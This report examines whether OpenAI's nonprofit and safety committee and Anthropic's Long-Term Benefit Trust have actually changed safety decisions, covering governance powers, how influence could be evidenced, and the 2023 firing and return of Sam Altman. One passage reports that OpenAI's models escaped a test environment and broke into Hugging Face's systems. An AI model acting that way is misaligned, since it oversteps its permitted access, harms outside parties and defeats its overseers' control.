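# Have OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust changed safety decisions? What the public evidence shows

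## Who are the nonprofit and trust owners, and what can they decide?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build large AI models and sell them to businesses and the public. Such companies normally answer only to their investors, but at these two a body with a public mission also has power over the board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's commercial company and appoints its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has up to five trustees, who own no equity, and elects a majority of the company's directors. Both bodies are mission-holders, meaning owners or controlling bodies whose duty is to a company's public mission.

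The powers of OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust matter most for safety. Each company publishes a safety framework, which sets rules for testing models and for the safeguards required before training or releasing them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The people who apply those rules also run the business, and a delayed model costs them revenue. The nonprofit or the Trust could in principle hold back a release that managers want, or replace the managers. Whether it legally can depends on company charters, classes of stock and, in OpenAI's case, an agreement with a state attorney general.

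### Why the founders wanted such an owner

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders thought researchers with no investors to repay could concentrate on what was good for people in general. But computing bills outgrew donations, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, leaving the nonprofit in charge of it.

Anthropic, by contrast, began as a company with investors, and its founders then had to work out how to attach a public duty to it. Seven people, most of them from OpenAI, founded it in 2021. The reasoning Anthropic published in 2023 rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who had no part in it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them,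 and directors are often paid in stock. The bigger a company's effects on outsiders, the worse this arrangement serves them, and Anthropic thought the effects of AI might be larger than those of any earlier technology.

Anthropic expected the Trust to step in during rare and extreme situations, not in everyday commercial decisions, where the company saw little conflict between profit and mission. For example, it described a leadership team that has to choose between testing a new model carefully for catastrophic risks and getting to market first.

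Both commercial companies are now public benefit corporations (PBCs). The directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The law lets directors decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic judged in 2023 that this was too weak by itself, because the PBC form allows directors to favour the public but does not make them accountable to it. Anthropic created the Trust to try to provide that accountability.

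### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

Until October 2025, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary (Fortune, 2026) and could dismiss the chief executive themselves. They fired Sam Altman in November 2023, though they took him back within days. Investors could not vote the directors out because a nonprofit has no shareholders. Fortune compared the arrangement to the one at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the parent company, Unilever, could not easily remove members of the independent board.

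In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation holds 26% of the equity. The Foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all of its directors, which a stake of that size would not give an ordinary shareholder. OpenAI accepted this arrangement in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

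Removing the chief executive therefore takes one more step than it did in 2023. The Foundation picks the commercial company's directors, and those directors hire and fire the chief executive. If they refused to dismiss him, the Foundation would have to replace them first. This formal obstacle may be small in practice, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board.

The same overlap is the main reason to doubt the Foundation's independence. It helps that the shared directors know what the company is doing, but the right to remove every company director then belongs largely to those same directors. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the final settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She was less comfortable about the shared directors: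 "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

The memorandum also lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and even halt a model's release. The committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because the committee can decide that following the Preparedness Framework was not enough, instead of only checking whether managers followed it.

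In the ordinary procedure Stokel-Walker describes, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the SSC steps in to change it, so a model can be released without the SSC's sign-off.

### Anthropic's Trust and its Class T stock

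The Trust took its present form in 2023, after two years as a plan in Anthropic's early investment documents. Its legal designers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it exists to pursue a purpose rather than to benefit named people. Its purpose, which is also the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers mention no such right for the public, whose interests the Trust is meant to represent.

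Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, so the founders had a hand in picking the original group. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, but neither the founders nor management can appoint a trustee today. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

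The Trust's formal power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, this stock carries the right to elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised board. It carries no economic rights and no vote on other stockholder matters. The original plan gave the Trust one of five board seats, then two, then three, and by 2026 it had four of seven. The class now consists of a single share, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it has no expiry date.

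However, the Trust's majority of board seats gives it a majority of votes only when those seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's charter as it stood shortly before the listing. One of the Trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026, which left three directors whom the Trust had chosen and three whom it had not. Under that charter, the chief executive, if he is a director, breaks a tied vote unless he has a conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, the Trust's three directors therefore could not have outvoted the other three on a release, even if they had all agreed. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

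The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party and transferring a majority of the company's shares. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, which analyzed an earlier version of the charter, found that the company had to give five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power. Such notice gives the trustees time to respond through the directors they elect, but no power to block the action. Five days is not long if they have to replace some of those directors. The examples do not include an ordinary product release to customers.

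Besides receiving notice, the trustees can give advice and, according to Morley and colleagues, request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Under the trust's documents, it is the trustees who must consult the company on certain key matters. Anthropic has said that its board will benefit from the trustees' expertise, but that statement doesn't oblige directors to follow their advice.

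Anthropic's safety committee belongs to the company's board, not to the Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a safety and risk committee of two directors. The Trust's control of the board has also relaxed one of the usual checks on management. According to the same report, that control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, so it need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on its nominating committee.

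### How others can overrule the Trust

The co-founders hold the other large block of power at Anthropic. Under the terms in the prospectus, Anthropic would issue one share of Class F stock, just before the listing, to a company that the seven co-founders own together. That share would carry 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. It would have no economic rights, and Anthropic could not dilute it by issuing more stock. Buyers of the publicly traded Class A shares would have at most 49.9% of the vote between them.

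Lichtenberg explains that the founders vote the share by majority. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three classes of directors with three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from two days before the shares began trading on 19 November, keeps the same division between the Trust's Class T stock and the founders' Class F share.

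The founders and the Trust hold separate powers rather than shares of a single vote. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, the founders win general stockholder votes, and the Trust fills most of the board. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to vote out a Class T director in an ordinary election; they would have to act against the Trust itself.

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained board seats, because Anthropic expected that it would have learned more by then and that the stakes would be higher. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their accounts that year, so outsiders could not judge whether a few large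 investors could easily make such changes.

In the pre-listing charter, loops found nothing that let stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Since the lawyers had described an override in 2023, loops inferred that it must be in the private trust agreement. The charter also referred to a private "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust seemed to be a party, and which might restrict its choice of directors.

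Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The cover of the prospectus, filed in October 2026, supports part of this. It describes a new Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, with votes "only on certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would need the employees' support to get rid of the Trust. Anthropic's staff would then have a formal say in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff had no vote and put pressure on the board by threatening to leave.

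So the Trust is protected against public shareholders, but much less so against a united company. A trustee who wanted to force a decision on the founders would have to consider whose side the employees would take.

### Does the Trust have a veto over releases?

Press accounts have sometimes suggested that the Trust has a veto, meaning a formal refusal that stops a decision management wanted, as distinct from advice or persuasion. A few days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article published in German translation as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the Trust as having authority to fill the board and block important decisions. If those decisions included model releases, the Trust would have roughly the same power as OpenAI's SSC, and its failure to use that power would be much more revealing.

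Anthropic's own documents, by contrast, suggest that the Trust chooses directors but does not make the company's decisions itself. In 2023 the company wrote that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence", and gave the choice to deploy an AI system as an example of what directors would weigh. According to the prospectus, the Trust's Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove directors but no vote on general stockholder matters. Popular AI reports that the filing also expressly denies the Trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. This is a commentator's account, but it is consistent with everything the company and its lawyers have published about the Trust since 2023.

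The Bilanz claim may still be true in a looser sense. Under the pre-listing charter, the Trust could veto the conversion of its own stock, though this is a matter of corporate structure. It can also threaten to replace directors, which might persuade the board to drop a plan. Neither power gives the Trust a right to stop a model's release.

The evidence suggests that the Trust has power over directors but no formal veto over releases. A private agreement could in theory contain a veto, but Anthropic would have had good reason to mention it, having spent three years presenting the Trust as a serious check on itself. It would also have had to warn people buying its shares that outsiders could block its releases.

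If the trustees learned of a release they thought dangerous, they could raise their objections with the directors and the chief executive. If that failed, they could replace some or all of the Class T directors with people who shared their view. The new majority could then order a halt, or dismiss a chief executive who would not comply. Each new director would still owe the duties of a PBC director, including to stockholders, and could not simply take orders from the Trust. These steps take time, and customers might have the model before the last one is complete. The release might not come before the board at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that such decisions go to the directors.

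In the table below, "direct" means that a body can act on its own authority, and "indirect" means that it must work through directors it appoints or shares with the company. For framework changes, the memorandum lets the SSC demand changes to safety procedures, but this is not a right to approve every revision in advance. For notice, the Foundation and the SSC count as indirect because they receive information through people who sit on or observe the commercial board.

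| Power | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove directors | Direct (every seat) | None | Direct (four of seven seats) |
| Remove the chief executive | Indirect | None | Indirect |
| Halt a release | Direct (through the SSC) | Direct | Indirect |
| Approve framework changes | Direct (through the SSC) | Direct (can require changes) | Indirect |
| Receive notice of major actions | Indirect | Indirect | Direct (certain actions only) |

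## What would count as evidence that an owner changed a decision?

The SSC and the Trust both have real powers, but having a power is different from using it, and using it may change nothing if managers would have done the same thing anyway. Influence here means that the decision would have been different without the mission-holder. Suppose managers planned to release a model in March, and a committee's objection moved the release to May. The committee had influence in that case. If the managers had already settled on May and the committee agreed, it had no influence, even if it held a formal vote.

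Political scientists who study lobbying face the same problem. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal relation between what someone wants and what happens. He warns that results alone can mislead, because a group that got its way may simply have wanted what the public wanted, and one that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. A mission-holder could likewise fail to stop a release but get it restricted to a few customers.

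Outsiders see only what the company decided, and rarely know what managers had planned before. Sometimes there is no public date to measure a delay against. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it was unclear when the model would otherwise have been released.

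### Four ways to change a decision

A mission-holder can order or forbid something, choose the directors, or give advice. It can also change a decision without doing anything, if managers drop a plan because they expect it to object.

An order or refusal should leave the clearest record, since it is a formal act by a particular body on a particular date. But that record may stay inside the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. The committee could withhold its approval, and the public would see only that a model was late. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its work covers the whole range of safety and security issues, so the reason need not be a catastrophic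 risk.

The choice of directors is much easier to see, because companies announce new directors by name. In one Anthropic announcement, Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, credited two departing trustees with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. Outsiders can't see whether those directors later voted differently than directors chosen by someone else would have. To connect an appointment to a model release, they would need to know that the directors disagreed about the release and that the Trust's appointees changed the result.

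Advice mostly leaves private traces, such as emails, notes and people's memories. This matters especially for Anthropic, whose trustees advise its leaders on major decisions (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Even a leaked memo advising delay would not show that the advice changed the decision if the managers already agreed with it. Questions can have an effect too, and Kolter has testified that the SSC sometimes delayed a model just by asking for more data before its final review.

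When managers drop a plan because they expect an objection, the mission-holder may never hear of the plan. Dür gives the example of European officials, who are likely to take the farm lobby's reaction into account before they propose a reform. At an AI company, the only trace might be an abandoned draft or a message in which a manager says the committee would never accept the idea. Without such a record, the case looks the same as an ordinary management decision.

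### What else could explain the decision

There are seven main rival causes to rule out:

- management's own judgment
- the safety framework's existing rules
- regulators
- staff
- investors
- rivals' timing
- technical delay

Several of these were present when OpenAI slowed work on Astra. The company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Managers who followed their own rules would have done this without a push from the SSC. The government was also involved. OpenAI told the White House about the delay (voluntarily, according to an official) while the administration was working out how to evaluate models before release. A member of OpenAI's technical staff said publicly that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance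 security".

The safeguards also took time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said its new security controls needed substantial engineering work and would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. Investors could have mattered too, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. Investors usually want products out quickly, but before a share sale they might prefer a delay to a security disaster.

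Regulators can change a release date without giving an order. A California law, SB 53, lets the state penalise a developer for violating its own published safety plan. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its plan with an earlier model, Fortune (2026) reported that the penalties could run into millions of dollars. A manager who delays a model to finish a promised test may therefore be trying to avoid a penalty sought by the attorney general.

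Competition can affect the rules as well as the timing. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training, arguing in its revised framework that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

Management's own judgment is probably the hardest cause to exclude, because the people running these companies often say they care about safety. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with a model it released in June 2026. She could have said this whether or not the trustees had given any advice. If the directors of OpenAI's commercial company vote for caution, they may just be meeting a legal duty. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires them to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits, on safety and security issues.

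Dates can rule out some explanations. If managers changed their plan before the mission-holder heard of it, the mission-holder's orders or advice about that plan cannot have caused the change. If engineers could not have finished the model any sooner, an objection made in the meantime did not delay it. A particularly useful case would be the SSC halting a model that had met every threshold in the safety framework. The thresholds could not explain that halt, though managers or regulators still might.

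These causes can also work together. Employees might warn a committee about a dangerous model, and the committee might then object. If managers would have ignored the employees alone, the committee would still have influenced the decision.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence grade describes how well a decision is tied to the mission-holder.

| Evidence grade | What ties the decision to the mission-holder | What would raise the grade |
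|---|---|---|
| Documented | Records from the time, such as minutes or emails, show what managers planned and how the mission-holder changed it | Nothing (this is the highest grade) |
| Attributed by a named source | A named person in a position to know says that the mission-holder changed the decision | A record from the time that confirms the account |
| Reported anonymously | A news organisation cites unnamed people with knowledge of the decision who say so | A participant who says the same thing on the record |
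| Inferred from timing | The decision changed soon after the mission-holder met, received a briefing or replaced a director | Someone with direct knowledge who says that the mission-holder caused the change |

Sworn testimony counts as attributed, because it is still one person's account, often given long after the event. It deserves more weight than an interview, since lying under oath is a crime. An anonymous claim doesn't get a higher grade because ten articles repeat it. Minutes showing only that a committee met don't raise a claim's grade either, because they don't show what effect the meeting had.

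A case can earn a high grade even if the influence was small, as when good records show that a committee delayed a model by one day. A named source can also be wrong about what managers would otherwise have done, so the rival causes still need checking. Dür warns against treating a gap in the sources as proof that nothing happened. A case inferred from timing may be true even though the evidence for it is weak.

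### How far to trust companies and their critics

Most of the available statements come from people with something to gain. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that its nonprofit will oversee safety, so it benefits when the SSC looks active. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, according to Morley and colleagues, so the company has a business reason to present the Trust as a serious check. Both companies also have reasons to play down outside control, because investors may dislike that people without shares can block a product, and chief executives may want credit for being careful.

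The overseers have mixed motives too. Dür notes that lobby groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or understate it to avoid provoking opponents. A trustee might similarly claim credit to justify the role, or keep quiet so that managers continue to confide in the Trust. Some overseers later join the company. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, so any account he now gave of the Trust's achievements would come from an employee.

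A company's explanation of a decision can also depend on the audience. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards it announced in August were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown the urgency. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, describes that day's announcement as a response to both the hack and Astra's abilities. OpenAI had a reason to avoid looking as if an embarrassing accident had forced it to act, while its critics had a reason to draw attention to the accident.

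Critics' claims therefore need discounting too. Not For Private Gain treats the hack as a possible sign of weak oversight, but acknowledges that it is unknown whether the SSC played any role in the events behind it. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is not evidence about what the committee did. The paper is more convincing when it concedes a point that hurts its case, as when it accepts, based on Kolter's testimony, that the SSC has used its power to delay releases.

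Kolter gave that testimony in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk portrayed OpenAI as consumed by profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), so an active safety committee helped the defence. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a rival, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Because of these interests, a specific claim with dates that someone else can check is worth more than a general assurance from either side, though the interests don't make either side's evidence false.

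### An invented example

Suppose a company with a committee like the SSC tells customers to expect a new model on 1 March. Managers brief the committee on 20 February. On 25 February the company postpones the launch, citing "further safety work", and it releases the model on 12 April, six weeks late.

This gets the lowest grade, inferred from timing. The briefing gave the committee a chance to object, but there is no evidence that it did. In its explanation, the company didn't say who wanted the extra work. Perhaps a test result had triggered a rule in the safety framework, or engineers needed six weeks to repair a safeguard. The managers may also have already chosen the delay and used the briefing to tell the committee about it.

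The case would be raised to "attributed" if a named committee member said on the record that managers still intended to ship on 1 March and postponed only because the committee objected. That would supply the missing part of the comparison, which is what managers would have decided on their own. A statement that the committee "reviewed and supported" the delay would not be enough, because the committee could have supported a delay that managers wanted anyway.

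An engineering schedule from 10 February that already gave 12 April as the launch date could weaken the case, because nothing the committee said at the briefing could then have caused the delay. The committee could still have influenced the date if it had objected earlier, or if managers had chosen the later date because they expected it to object.

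## What did the reversed firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 show?

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The firing is the most open use of power by either the nonprofit or Anthropic's Trust, and few corporate disputes have left so many records. Many of them came out in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The records clearly show that the directors made the decision themselves. It is less clear how much safety concerns influenced them, or whether their defeat means that the nonprofit never really had control.

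### From the firing to the return

Altman sat on the six-member board, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, chaired it. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), these four signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

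On Friday, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had fired him and was about to announce it. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more reported departures that Friday, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, seemed ready to accept the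 change. It told the Associated Press that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The directors answered with a second statement, calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours that night. Murati wrote "Sam this is very bad" at about half past two on Monday morning, after Altman asked whether things were going well or badly.

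Later on Monday the pressure shifted to the directors. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to all other OpenAI employees. Staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

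Most of the investor pressure on record came from Microsoft. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and that Nadella, its chief executive, backed Altman openly. Altman's texts show that Nadella also helped negotiate who would sit on the nonprofit's board, although Microsoft had no vote on it. When D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new board, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work".

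On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the board. Altman returned without a board seat and faced an investigation by outside lawyers. He got the seat back on 8 March 2024, when the board announced the results.

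### Was safety the motive?

According to the summary that OpenAI published, outside lawyers from the firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. They attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, who had expected his removal to ease management problems inside the company.

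The lawyers found fault with both sides. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had moved fast, without a full inquiry, advance warning to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review warrants caution. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed any particular incident. The lawyers also worked for a committee of the board that had replaced the one they were judging. In testimony reported in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the firing. But Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

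Toner and McCauley objected as soon as the summary came out. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Their complaint was about honesty and oversight, and neither claimed that the board had fired Altman over one dangerous product. At the 2026 trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

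McCauley was more specific. In her deposition a lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone out in India without a joint safety board's review.
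- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He falsely reported that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- He falsely claimed that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

The lawyer chose the wording, and McCauley mostly just answered yes, but four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise. The dispute over the expert had gone on for months. OpenAI had considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for work on AI safety, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. Toner testified that Altman had contributed to the board "significantly being deadlocked".

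Other complaints had little to do with safety. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT existed, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She had said the same in a 2024 interview, well before the trial. She also testified that the directors found out only indirectly that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, which invested in other companies. He had sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

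Sutskever's complaints were mostly about management. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he had thought termination was the right response. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the trial, he connected his complaints to OpenAI's purpose, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

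But much of the memo was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One passage concerned the alleged exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted that, in hindsight, he realized he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is the best evidence that Altman misled a colleague about a safety procedure, although it doesn't establish that the model was dangerous or that it skipped review. Murati did not see her quarrel with Altman as one about safety, and called her concerns "completely management related".

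Altman denied the accusation of dishonesty. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, so no one ruled on whether Altman had misled his directors. Musk said he would appeal. SecurityWeek reported that the judge had also told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

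The trial produced testimony under oath from witnesses with very different interests. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and wanted to justify their vote to fire Altman, while Altman was defending his job. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI. Sutskever also still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so testimony that hurt OpenAI could help his new company but reduce the value of his shares.

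WilmerHale's finding and the directors' accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors voted to remove Altman, whose reports they no longer believed, rather than to stop a model they thought unsafe. Some of those reports were about whether models had passed a safety review. WilmerHale accepted that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, including the claim that Altman's lack of candour hindered the board's work, which included making sure that powerful AI benefited people in general.

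Some directors also seem to have feared Altman controlling AGI. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Some of them read the memos as proof that Altman held humanity's future in his hands and could not be trusted with it, according to the New Yorker investigation summarised in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Concern about safety therefore probably made his alleged dishonesty seem more serious to them. There is much less evidence that a particular safety dispute caused the firing.

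### Why the board gave way

Nobody legally overruled the directors, and WilmerHale agreed that the board had the right to fire its chief executive. The directors backed down because the company's value lay largely in its staff, who could leave.

Unlike an employee who resigns alone, the 700 who signed the letter could expect to keep their salaries and their team, because Microsoft had offered to hire them together and already ran OpenAI's models on its computers. Microsoft may also have had the right to keep using the technology. Heath quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that describes a 2023 agreement giving Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. If that is correct, the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit with a lab that had almost no staff.

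Employees' shares gave them another reason to act together. As Microsoft discussed hiring everyone, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in a text message that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. This was not a promise from Microsoft, but it indicates how much the staff had at stake. Shares in an AI laboratory that has lost its researchers are worth very little. Someone who expected most colleagues to leave therefore had good reason to sign, regardless of what they thought of Altman, and each new signature made a mass departure more likely.

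That doesn't prove that most people signed for money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever, with about $4 billion in vested shares, testified that he had not worried about losing them. He said he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

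The directors considered letting OpenAI collapse. At one meeting, executives warned them that the company would be destroyed without Altman and argued that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her reasoning can be defended, since a charity whose duty is to humanity might prefer no company at all to a dangerous one. But Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, so the research would have continued after a closure, with many of the same people working at a company that had no board above it responsible for upholding such a mission.

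The board also sought help from Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

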